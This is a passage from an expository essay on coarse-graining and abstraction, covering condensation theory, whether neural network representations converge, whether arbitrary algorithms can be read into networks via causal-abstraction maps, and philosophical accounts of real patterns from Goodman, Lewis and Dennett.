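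Eisenstat calls the answers to the questions the given variables and the contents of the notebooks the latent variables. Suppose the questions are "What is in X₁?" and "What is in X₂?", where X₁ and X₂ each contain one copy of S and a separate noise bit. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch.

| Arrangement of the notebooks | Asked about X₁ | Asked about X₂ | Asked about both |
|---|---|---|---|
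| A separate notebook for each part | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One compressed notebook for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S in a notebook with both tags, each noise bit in its own | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No arrangement can do better than 2, 2 and 3 bits, because the answers contain that much information. Only the arrangement in the bottom row achieves all three, by treating S as a separate concept. It beats separate notebooks only if visitors can ask both questions at once. Demski admits that this assumption is hard to justify except by the results it makes possible.

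An arrangement that achieves the minimum for every combination of questions is a perfect condensation. Eisenstat compares two perfect condensations of the same given variables and proves that, for any set of questions, the combined contents of all the notebooks in one library that bear on that set determine the combined contents of the corresponding notebooks in the other. These include notebooks that also bear on other questions. Two agents may therefore disagree about whether a piece of information belongs in a general notebook or a more specific one, but not about what the notebooks contain together. The uniqueness of natural latents is a special case in which a single notebook holds everything the parts share.

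Perfect condensation is often impossible, so Eisenstat has studied near-perfect cases. His *Research directions in condensation* (July 2026) describes how much agreement to expect between two agents in these cases. If each agent's latents are well separated, meaning they bear on sufficiently different sets of questions, the two agents' latents match one to one. If only one agent's latents are well separated, each of those latents matches a group of the other agent's. If neither agent's are, a small set of one agent's latents still determines each of the other's.

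Eisenstat uses a random walk, in which a walker repeatedly steps left or right with equal probability, to illustrate the weakest kind of agreement. One agent records the walker's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on, while another divides the walk at different times. Their records don't match point for point, but a few positions from one are enough to estimate a position in the other. He acknowledges that the theory needs less artificial examples and suspects that many natural ones, such as the colours at different points in a scene, will not allow near-perfect condensation.

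Condensation depends less on how the data are divided. If the given variables are the four separate readings, the best arrangement puts S in a notebook tagged with the questions about its two copies, without anyone having to sort the readings into two parts. But the list of questions still matters. If visitors can ask only about "both copies of S" or "both noise bits", no notebook has more than one tag, and S is just the answer to one question.

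Demski similarly notes that dividing observations into variables already puts a conceptual frame on them. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and prefers to explain agreement between agents without assuming a universally correct way to represent the world. Demski replies that Eisenstat's own theorems give conditions under which one set of latents is correct. Condensation privileges those latents only relative to a criterion that includes a given list of questions, so both can be right.

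### Do neural networks converge?

Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that more than three years of work on natural abstractions had produced no major experiments. Most of the relevant evidence has come from other researchers, who compare how neural networks represent their inputs. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and treats inputs with similar representations as similar. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network processes images and the other text. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

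In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test with a correction for chance. For 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, they compared the vision model's representations of 1,024 images with the language model's representations of the matching texts. Like Huh and colleagues, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best match.

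Some measures of similarity compare the overall arrangement of all 1,024 items. Larger models score higher on these by chance, because their representations contain more numbers and because having more layers gives more opportunities for a chance match. Another kind of measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many are shared. For any one pair of layers, the overlap expected by chance is about 1 percent, however large the models are.

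To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images and texts no longer matched, then counted only the similarity that exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores. With centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall arrangement, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by the overlap between neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As language models improve, they match vision models more closely on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between items, even for close neighbours.

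Other recent work supports this distinction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "already overwhelming", but says that convergence is linked with performance only when it is measured by the overlap between neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measures the two kinds of agreement separately by pairing each test of which items are related with a matching test that also accounts for distance.

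Agreement about neighbours is relevant to coarse-graining because someone would naturally group close neighbours together. But it doesn't determine where one group ends and the next begins. Two models could give a row of colour samples the same neighbours and still put the boundary between blue and green in different places.

The choice of test items can also make models look more alike than they are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that in a sparse set of items, models may agree only because no better match is available. If a set contains three pictures of dogs, for example, most models will group them together. With thousands of dog pictures, the models would have to agree about which dogs resemble each other. The paper also finds that the upward trend levels off with newer language models, and concludes that the evidence shows "shared coarse semantics, not shared representations".

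### A shared world or shared data?

Networks could also converge because people built and trained them in similar ways. Many large models have similar designs, and they learn mostly from text that people wrote and pictures that people took. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Untrained models, whose parameters were random, had a CKA similarity of 0.864, while trained models scored only 0.612, so by this measure training made the models less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared data. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found misleading without correction, so the size of the gap may not mean much. But a high score doesn't show that two networks have learned the same thing about the world, since the untrained networks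 scored high without having learned anything.

*Representing Beauty* (2025) defends the stronger interpretation with two other findings. Researchers have translated between the representations of different networks without matched examples, and found similarities between networks and human brains. The translations show that the networks' representations have a similar overall shape, but networks that learned from similar human data might share that shape even if the stronger interpretation is wrong.

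Comparing models with brains is a less independent test than it seems. No brain learned from the internet, but people wrote the text there and photographed what interested them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives more specific predictions from the Platonic hypothesis, for example that larger models, and models that handle images as well as text, should resemble brain activity more closely. Confirming these predictions would not establish that independent minds settle on the same abstractions, since a larger model may also be better at reproducing human ways of dividing up the world.

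The theoretical argument for the Platonic hypothesis has a related weakness. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the argument assumes every sensor gives a different reading for each event. A camera and a written description would then both preserve everything, and the same statistical pattern would appear in each. Real sensors give the same reading for most events that differ only in detail, and which events they merge depends on how people built them. The assumption therefore leaves out the coarse-graining that happens before a network learns anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts a more modest reading, in which models converge on the structure behind their observations, but rejects the inference from this to a single underlying reality.

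A better test would use a mind that had not learned from people. The chess program AlphaZero comes close, because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Researchers still found that it had formed concepts that human players use. Shared data can't explain this, but the shared task might, since AlphaZero and human players play on the same board with the same rules and the same goal.

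The evidence so far therefore supports convergence among observers who have a good deal in common. This shows that their choice of abstractions isn't arbitrary, but not that observers with other senses, sizes or aims would make the same choice. Some abstractions require observers to have more in common than others do. The concept of a counterfeit banknote requires observers who use money, while temperature requires little more than an interest in objects that contain many molecules, which every creature made of many molecules probably has.

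The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts only that many minds will converge on the same abstractions, so its defenders can treat any mind that doesn't as an exception. A testable version would have to specify the abstraction and the observers who should reach it.

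## Can any algorithm be read into any neural network?

Two neural networks with similar representations may still reach their answers in different ways. To find out how a network reaches its answers, researchers look for an algorithm whose steps match its internal activity. The network's microstate is a long list of numbers, called activations, while the algorithm has only a few variables, so matching them requires a coarse-graining. This raises an old worry from the philosophy of mind that someone with enough freedom in grouping a system's states could find any computation in it.

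### Computing rocks

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) made this worry famous. Suppose a program cycles a traffic light through green, amber and red. A rock warming in the sun is never in exactly the same microstate twice. Someone records its microstate at six successive seconds and labels the first and fourth "green", the second and fifth "amber", and the third and sixth "red". Under these labels, the rock has run the program twice. Other labels would turn the same six microstates into six steps of a chess program.

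Geiger, Harding and Icard explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that such arguments work against theories that require little more than a mapping from physical states to computational ones. Many philosophers concluded that a mapping must also reflect cause and effect. A traffic light program determines what would happen if a pedestrian pressed a button, but the rock's six labelled states don't, because they cover only a history in which nobody pressed it. David Chalmers proposed in the 1990s that the parts of a computation must correspond to separate parts of the physical system, and that these must affect one another as the program requires. Labels chosen afterwards can fit any single history, but fitting all the histories that would have followed from different causes seemed much harder.

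### Swapping values between two inputs

Nobody can run this test thoroughly on a brain, but researchers can run it on an artificial network because they can read and change every activation. One common test case is a puzzle that psychologists also give to children and chimpanzees. The solver sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

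To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher follows four steps:

1. Run the network on one input, such as circle, circle, star, star. Both pairs match, so the answer is yes.
2. Run it on a second input, such as circle, square, star, star.
3. Use an alignment map to translate each run's activations into a new list, in which certain entries are reserved for "the first pair matches".
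4. Copy those entries from the second list into the first, translate the result back into activations, and let the network finish.

After the same swap in the algorithm, the first pair no longer matches but the second still does, so the algorithm's answer changes to no. The network passes if its answer is also no. Its score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of such swaps it passes. If the network passed every possible swap, the algorithm would be a causal abstraction of it, at least for values that real inputs can produce.

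The alignment map is needed because a neuron rarely corresponds to a single variable. Suppose one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b. Copying either neuron would alter both variables, but adding the two activations gives 2a, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2b. A map that uses only weighted sums is called linear, and a rotation is a linear map that leaves all distances unchanged. According to Geiger and colleagues, earlier researchers could not find the matching-pairs algorithm in groups of individual neurons, but they did find it after a rotation. A computer found this rotation by adjusting it repeatedly to raise the score.

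### How a map can contain the algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences and digital images can.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to identify the exact input.
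- For each layer and each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations leads to that answer.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct answers.

These conditions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with random weights almost certainly meets the second one.

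The proof constructs the map in two stages. The first recodes the activations so that each entry in the new list is enough to identify the exact input, which is possible because a real number can have infinitely many digits. The entry reserved for "the first pair matches" therefore determines the value of that variable, along with everything else about the input.

A swap produces a list whose entries identify different inputs. No real input would produce such a list, so the proof can map it to any activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. In the example above, that answer is "no", so the map sends the mixed list to activations that lead to "no". The network need not have compared the two pairs, because whoever built the map already made the comparison when working out the algorithm's answer. Similarly, whoever labelled the rock's microstates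 supplied the traffic light program. Requiring the right response to interventions doesn't prevent this, because the builder can also tailor the map to states that occur only under intervention.

### Maps for networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small reversible networks to serve as non-linear maps. On the matching-pairs task, where guessing would score about 50 percent, their most complex map scored over 80 percent with a network whose weights were still random.

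Their second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. When the models had random weights, the algorithm could be aligned with all of them with 100 percent accuracy. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters could not do the task even after full training, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately than before training.

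An eight-layer map scored nearly 100 percent from the start of training, although the largest model didn't begin to learn the task until about step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers scored lower at first and reached 100 percent as training went on, while linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. Measuring how complex a map must be to score well therefore gives information about the network that the best score does not.

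Training doesn't always find a map. For an algorithm that copies the first object in the matching-pairs task before computing the answer, the score stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million. This difficulty is real, as Geiger and colleagues emphasize, but the scores on the other algorithms show that it doesn't reliably prevent arbitrary algorithms from being read into a network.

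### Does the map work on new inputs?

The Pythia experiments used different sentences to train and test the maps, but the same names could appear in both. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, the non-linear map for the random model failed, but the one for the trained model still scored perfectly. The random model's map had apparently depended on particular names, while the trained model's map reflected something that model does with names in general.

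Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the theorem on this kind of difference. They accept that, in a minimal sense, every network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task, because with the right map a researcher can control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behavior. An explanation should also help us predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child solves the matching-pairs puzzle for shapes and faces by using the algorithm, we expect the child to solve it for arrows too, provided they can tell up from down. We can't make that kind of prediction from a map tailored to a fixed list of inputs.

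They also describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but never separately computes whether the second pair matches. The first two results determine the third, so a reversible map can make the circuit count as using the matching-pairs algorithm. The two-coin example allowed the same choice of variables. But in this circuit, setting only the first pair's result requires changing both the stored value and how the circuit computes the final answer. The need for this second change suggests that the algorithm's variables don't fit the way the circuit works.

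A theory of what internal states represent might rule out such maps. Geiger and colleagues count part of a system as representing a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The third criterion requires a choice between algorithms. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. We can call the exception a mistake only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well. Other philosophers would allow only "natural" mappings, or would settle the meaning of internal states separately. Geiger and colleagues point out that such restrictions need support from something beyond our ability to control the system.

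The network determines whether a map works on unfamiliar names, but which unfamiliar inputs it should work on depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Geiger and colleagues therefore expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the kind of system, the task and the purpose of the explanation. So the algorithm, like the macrostates discussed earlier, is privileged relative to a criterion.

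### Several algorithms for one network

Even with restrictions, the answer may not be unique. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether linear maps can distinguish between two algorithms that always give the same answer, "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)". They trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. With linear maps, each network scored essentially 100 percent on the algorithm it was trained to use. On the other algorithm, the first network scored about 75 percent and the second about 65 percent. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

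Restricting the maps to linear ones thus identified the right algorithm in both cases, but the test was easy. Because training had forced each network to store the algorithm's variables in designated neurons, a very simple map was bound to work. Networks trained without this constraint may store their variables in other ways.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also find algorithms that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent English model follows this rule, but a linear map can make one appear to.

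Suppose a network contains two readings, with values invented for this example. The gender reading is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and it has no effect on the verb. The verb reading is negative when the network will output "is" and positive when it will output "are". The map's first entry is the gender reading, and its second is the verb reading minus the gender reading.

| Sentence | Gender reading | Verb reading | Entries after mapping | Verb |
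|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man ..." | −1 | −1 | −1, 0 | is |
| "The woman ..." | 1 | −1 | 1, −2 | is |
| "The man ..." with the first entry from "The woman ..." | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | are |

To translate back, the map adds the first entry to the second. Changing the gender entry therefore changes the verb reading too, although gender doesn't affect that reading when the network runs normally. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which joins a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers outputs. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has both kinds of direction and its inputs form tight enough, well-separated groups. Rotations can produce parasite features too, but only under stricter conditions, because they can't amplify a small difference.

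The experiments used a rotation followed by stretching in just two dimensions. With this map, swapping the subject's gender in Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, made the verb required by the absurd rule about 17 times as likely relative to the alternative, at the layer where the effect was largest. The best rotation without stretching achieved a factor of about 8. In the older GPT-2 Medium, rotation alone did slightly better than rotation with stretching, with factors of about 13 and 12. This could mean that rotations find parasites in GPT-2.

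The second experiment tested a more plausible algorithm. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it has an internal variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly freer map appeared to succeed.

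Sutter, Yao and colleagues used three checks to show that the discovery was a parasite:

- **Plotting the two dimensions.** They moved the network's state around the plane that the map had found and recorded the answers. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. When they did the same for real agreement between subjects and verbs, singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produced the matching verb.
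- **Removing them.** Without these two dimensions, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right, compared with 99.1 percent normally. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1 percent.
- **Trying nonsense.** A carry should change the answer by ten. They trained new maps to make the same carry signal change it by each amount from one to nine, and every map succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time.

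The nonsense check is the most convincing because no sensible method of addition adds seven because of a carry. The removal check is weaker because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. In another nonsense test, a review's topic (food or entertainment) steered Llama's judgment of whether it was positive.

These checks don't completely define a parasite. The two directions must be causally unrelated, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define in a network. They offer two signs that directions are unrelated: the concepts are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect the boundary that the other sets. Recognizing the first sign requires knowledge of the subject. We can dismiss the link between gender and verb number because we know English grammar, but we may not know enough about an unfamiliar concept inside a network to make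 the same judgment.

### Why prefer simple maps?

Allowing only simple maps makes it possible for a proposed algorithm to fail the test. If any map is allowed, a high score may reflect only the computation inside the map. A linear map can compute much less, so its success is better evidence about the network, though that evidence still needs checking because of parasite features.

Simplicity depends on vocabulary, as it did with the coins, but here the network's structure gives some reason to prefer one vocabulary. Its layers work largely by taking weighted sums of activations, so later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. The linear restriction therefore has a basis in how networks operate, independent of a researcher's convenience. But this doesn't guarantee that networks store every variable linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly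 in a large language model trained in the usual way, but they cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol in the direction of the activations and its position in their size.

We can't find out how common such cases are by testing only linear maps, because that assumes part of the answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues noticed that the scores of linear maps followed Pythia's improvement at the task more closely than those of non-linear maps. They took this as intuitive support for linear storage but could not justify the inference formally. In some cases the linear map outperformed the model, which suggests that the map, too, may have learned some of the task. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise some compromise between a map's accuracy and its complexity. Researchers who used simpler methods to read information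 out of networks had to make the same compromise and never agreed on how.

Tests of how Llama does addition illustrate the risks of that compromise. Searches using rotations found no carry variable, and searches using a slightly freer map found a spurious one. The model may still represent the carry non-linearly, which neither kind of map could reveal.

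## Is a pattern less real because a purpose picks it out?

Every criterion considered so far needs something that the system doesn't supply, such as a tolerance for error, an outcome or a limit on the complexity of maps. We could conclude that groupings are conveniences and only the microstates are real. Or we could say that having a reason to look for a grouping doesn't make it less real. Philosophers were arguing about this long before anyone measured causal emergence, often starting from a puzzle about colour.

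### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman posed the puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalizations imply different colors for an emerald first dug up in 2051.

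Goodman called a predicate projectible if we can reasonably extend it from observed cases to new ones. Grue things are green if examined before 2050 and blue otherwise, and bleen things are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Goodman argued that we can't rule out grue just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on the language. A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green things as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own answer was that green is better entrenched, because people have used it in many successful predictions. That describes our habits but doesn't explain why they should keep working.

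The puzzle affects coarse-grainings too. Closure, effective information and natural latents all take probabilities as given, but a researcher has to estimate them from a record. From a record of a thousand steps of the two-bit system, the researcher might estimate that the first bit flips with probability 0.1. The same record would fit equally well with a probability that jumps to 0.9 at step 1,001. To reject the jump, the researcher needs a standard of simplicity that isn't in the record.

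### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are objectively more natural than others. If every set of things counts as sharing a property, any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many. Resemblance must then consist in sharing natural properties. Levels of description multiply just as easily. Robertson and Wilson (2024) point out in *Levels of Explanation* that dropping decimal places creates a new level, and so does any other arbitrary choice of details to leave out.

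Lewis had another reason to distinguish natural properties from the rest, which came from his account of laws of nature. He took the laws to be the generalizations of whichever true theory best combines simplicity and strength. But anyone can make a theory look simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. "Everything is F" is then as strong as the original theory. Lewis blocked this by allowing only theories whose basic terms stand for natural properties. He also used naturalness to explain how words have definite meanings, since our past uses of "green" fit grue just as well.

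Lewis expected physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, with mass and charge as likely examples. He counted other properties as more natural the more simply they can be defined from those.

Critics object that calling some properties natural names the problem without solving it. Nobody can observe naturalness, and every past prediction that succeeded using "green" would also have succeeded using "grue", so a grue speaker could insist that grue is the natural property. Lewis argued that the distinction between natural and unnatural properties is worth accepting as basic because it explains so much else. This is a good reason to believe that some properties are natural, but it doesn't tell us which.

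Naturalness also gives limited help in choosing a coarse-graining. A gas molecule's kinetic energy is proportional to its mass times the square of its speed. The average of this quantity is hardly simpler to define than the average of mass times the cube of speed. Yet two different gases in thermal contact reach the same average kinetic energy and different averages of mass times speed cubed. Kinetic energy is the better guide to temperature mainly because of how gases behave, not because its definition is shorter.

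### Dennett's bar codes

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test for whether a pattern is real that doesn't require a list of natural properties. He illustrated it with six rectangles printed by a program. Each has ten rows of 90 dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black squares. The program also flipped some dots at random.

The most direct way to send someone a frame is a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. The sender could instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. If a fraction p of the dots are exceptions, an efficient list takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

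H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Frame | Noise | Bits needed to list the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 |
| B | 10% | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 |
| E | 33% | 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars themselves takes a few more bits. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bars are therefore real in the first five frames but not in F, although the same program printed all six frames.

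The test doesn't depend on whether a reader can see the pattern. If someone rewrote frame B in hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, the shorter description would still exist, even though a reader would see no bars because runs of ten don't divide evenly into fours.

Whether a frame has a description shorter than its bit map depends somewhat on the language used. Two people could agree to call the sixth frame "F", which takes far fewer than 900 bits. Dennett replies that a general system must be able to name all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names would be as long as the bit maps. In any one language, fewer than one frame in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than its bit map. But people who use different languages may disagree about which frames those are, so Dennett's test doesn't entirely remove Goodman's problem.

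Two observers can also be right to use different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a sequence like frame E. Jones relies on the bars and is wrong 33 percent of the time. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5 percent of the time. If each bets a dollar at even odds, Jones gains an average of 34 cents per bet and Brown gains 90. But if Brown's calculations take three times as long, Jones gains $1.02 in the time Brown gains 90 cents. Both patterns are real, since neither gambler could profit from an illusion. The better one to use depends on how much time the gambler has and how costly an error is.

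### "At least one physically possible perspective"

James Ladyman and Don Ross tightened Dennett's test in *Everything Must Go* (2007). In the version that Dewhurst quotes, a pattern is real if it meets two conditions:

- It is projectible from at least one physically possible perspective.
- It describes some structure more efficiently than the bit map does, and from at least one such perspective an observer could not track some aspect of that structure without it.

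A perspective is physically possible if the laws of physics allow something to occupy it and gather data there, even if nothing ever does. Markings on a flower that reflect only ultraviolet light form a real pattern even if no creature can see them. A pattern that could be detected only with faster-than-light signals is not real.

Ladyman and Ross thus avoid depending on any particular observer by considering every possible one. As a result, a great many patterns count as real. Jones's bars count because someone with little computing power needs them, and Brown's regularity counts because someone with more can use it to predict the noise. The definition separates real patterns from illusions but doesn't rank the real ones.

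Ladyman and Ross also gave a stricter version, which rules out a pattern if a computationally simpler one supports the same predictions. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that this would leave at most one real pattern in any set of data, even though several causes may have produced the data. Oceanographers, for example, find many patterns in measurements of sea height. The Earth's rotation raises the surface at the equator about 20 kilometres above its level at the poles. Uneven gravity puts the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka. Influences such as tides, currents and wind produce smaller differences, including one of about 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal.

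McAllister himself concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are, because any data can be described as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. A rule that the remainder must stay below, say, 10 percent would be a human convention. He is right that there is no natural cut-off, but patterns can still differ greatly in how well they fit. Half the dots in frame D disagree with a checkerboard, so describing the frame as a checkerboard with a list of exceptions saves nothing, while describing it as bars saves about 800 bits.

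### Is causal emergence a real pattern?

Dewhurst uses this framework to interpret Hoel's first theory of causal emergence. The theory's measure, effective information, draws on an account of causation, developed by James Woodward and others, that is mainly about how scientists explain and control things. Dewhurst doubts that this account can establish new causal powers. Nobody can set a macrostate without also setting a microstate, so any extra power at the macroscale should come with a matching change at the microscale. But when a researcher groups microstates into macrostates, "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system".

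In *Causal emergence from effective information: Neither causal nor emergent?* (2021), Dewhurst concludes that the emergence is epistemic, meaning that it concerns what observers can predict and explain, and that the macroscale is best understood as a real pattern. In the eight-state system, the description "the first seven states lead only to one another, and the eighth leads to itself" is much shorter than a table of 64 probabilities, and it supports reliable predictions.

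A defender can answer with an example from *Causal Emergence 2.0*. An incoming signal may be sufficient to make a neuron fire without being sufficient for any exact exchange of ions, because random molecular motion affects the details. This would be true even if nobody had studied neurons. The example is a good reason to treat firing as the effect, but it doesn't answer the earlier point that the exact microstate is also sufficient for firing.

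Dennett's paper suggests a better answer. He argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power, which experimenters can test by changing one thing at a time. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will more reliably persuade passers-by in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to them predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or typeface does. Dewhurst accepts that if causation is nothing more than such dependences, as Holly Andersen argues, macrostates have causal powers in the only sense there is. But microstates would have them in the same sense, so this answer makes high-level causes real but no stronger than low-level ones.

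### Objective once there is a purpose

These arguments support a middle view, on which purposes belong to people but whether a grouping serves a purpose is a matter of fact. Dennett remarks that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart of those waters than with a road map of Kansas. The chart's makers chose what to include with sailors in mind and left out most of what is there, but that doesn't make the rocks it shows any less real.

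Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, applies the same idea to physics. In his view, whether a high-level thing is real depends on how useful theories that include it are for explaining and predicting. A small box of fluid contains about 10²⁴ atoms, so a complete description needs 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for their positions and velocities. Fluid dynamics describes the same box with a few smooth functions, such as density, pressure and temperature. Physicists can derive the equations of fluid dynamics from the motion of the atoms, but in practice they still need those equations. Wallace adds that anyone who counts only fundamental things as real would also have to deny that atoms and the scientists who study them are real.

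Liu and Zhang express the middle view in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps that preserve them. A researcher fixes a microscopic description, a set of allowed coarse-grainings and an attribute P, such as symmetry or predictive efficiency. The researcher then looks for

Q* = the allowed coarse-graining Q with the highest P(Q),

where P(Q) is the value of the attribute in the description that Q produces. This makes the choice less dependent on the observer, because everyone uses the same standard instead of a favourite perspective. But Liu and Zhang write that there is "no attribute-independent or constraint-independent best view of the system". There may also be no winner if the set of candidates is infinite, and even a unique winner may score lower than the microscopic description.

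Constraints can matter as much as the attribute. In the two-bit system, total information is highest when all four states are kept separate, while information as a share of the maximum is highest for the first bit. But two researchers who disagree about which measure to use will both choose the first bit if they need exactly two macrostates, because the measures are then identical. People with different aims may therefore settle on the same grouping because they face the same constraints.

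### Where the comparison with velocity fails

On the middle view, a purpose is like the frame of reference for a velocity, because the question has a factual answer only after it is specified. But velocities are easy to convert between frames. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train going 100 is moving at 105 relative to the ground, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert either of the passenger's speeds into the other.

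Most groupings can't be converted into one another. Total cholesterol, for example, doesn't determine the difference between LDL and HDL. Dennett makes a similar objection to Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations of a person's beliefs to Fahrenheit and Celsius. The two scales never disagree about the temperature, but two people who both predict their friend Ella's behavior well may still disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

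The comparison also makes groupings seem more equal than they are. Physicists have evidence against a privileged state of rest. McAllister recounts how nineteenth-century physicists explained the current produced by moving a magnet past a conductor differently from the current produced by moving the conductor past the magnet. The measurements were the same in both cases, and Einstein concluded in 1905 that only the relative motion mattered. The laws of physics take the same form in every frame that moves steadily, but only some groupings have laws of their own. An experimenter can tell groupings apart by checking that the first bit has its own transition probabilities and that "both bits are 0" doesn't.

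Finally, it takes only three numbers to specify a frame's velocity, one for each direction in space. Nobody has a comparable way to specify a purpose, so "relative to a purpose" is much less definite than "relative to the road".

### Groupings that serve nearly every purpose

A realist can accept the middle view and reply that some groupings serve nearly every purpose. Franklin-Hall's *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* defines natural kinds as the categories that best serve both us and a wide range of agents with other aims and abilities. She considers this account anti-realist because it defines kinds by their usefulness, but argues that the resulting kinds are largely independent of anyone's point of view.

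In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman further supports the realist by arguing that real objects show up in more than one way. Some scientists, including Henri Poincaré, accepted atoms only after unrelated methods gave matching values for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole. Temperature also shows up in many ways, including the pressure of a gas, the colour of hot iron and the speed of a chemical reaction. A realist can say that if a grouping is useful for nearly every purpose, its dependence on a purpose hardly matters.

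However, wide use can be misleading. *Carving joints into nature* (Dubova and Goldstone, 2023) argues that scientists' concepts influence the evidence scientists later use to judge those concepts. Researchers measure the features that define a category more accurately than other features, and they seldom look for differences within it. Historians have found hundreds of alternatives even to the periodic table, which looks like a grouping that would suit everyone. Earth scientists have one that groups elements by their geological features.

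The realist also has to say which purposes count. Suppose the purpose is always to predict which of two groups of states a four-state system will be in next. There are seven ways to divide four states into two groups, so there are seven such questions. If the system scrambles states 1, 2 and 3 and never leaves state 4, then knowing only whether it is in state 4 is as good as knowing the exact state for all seven. In the two-bit system, knowing only the first bit is enough for one question, knowing only the second bit is enough for another, and knowing only whether the bits are equal is enough for a third. The other four questions require the exact state. So a system's transition matrix determines whether it has a grouping that serves every purpose on the list.

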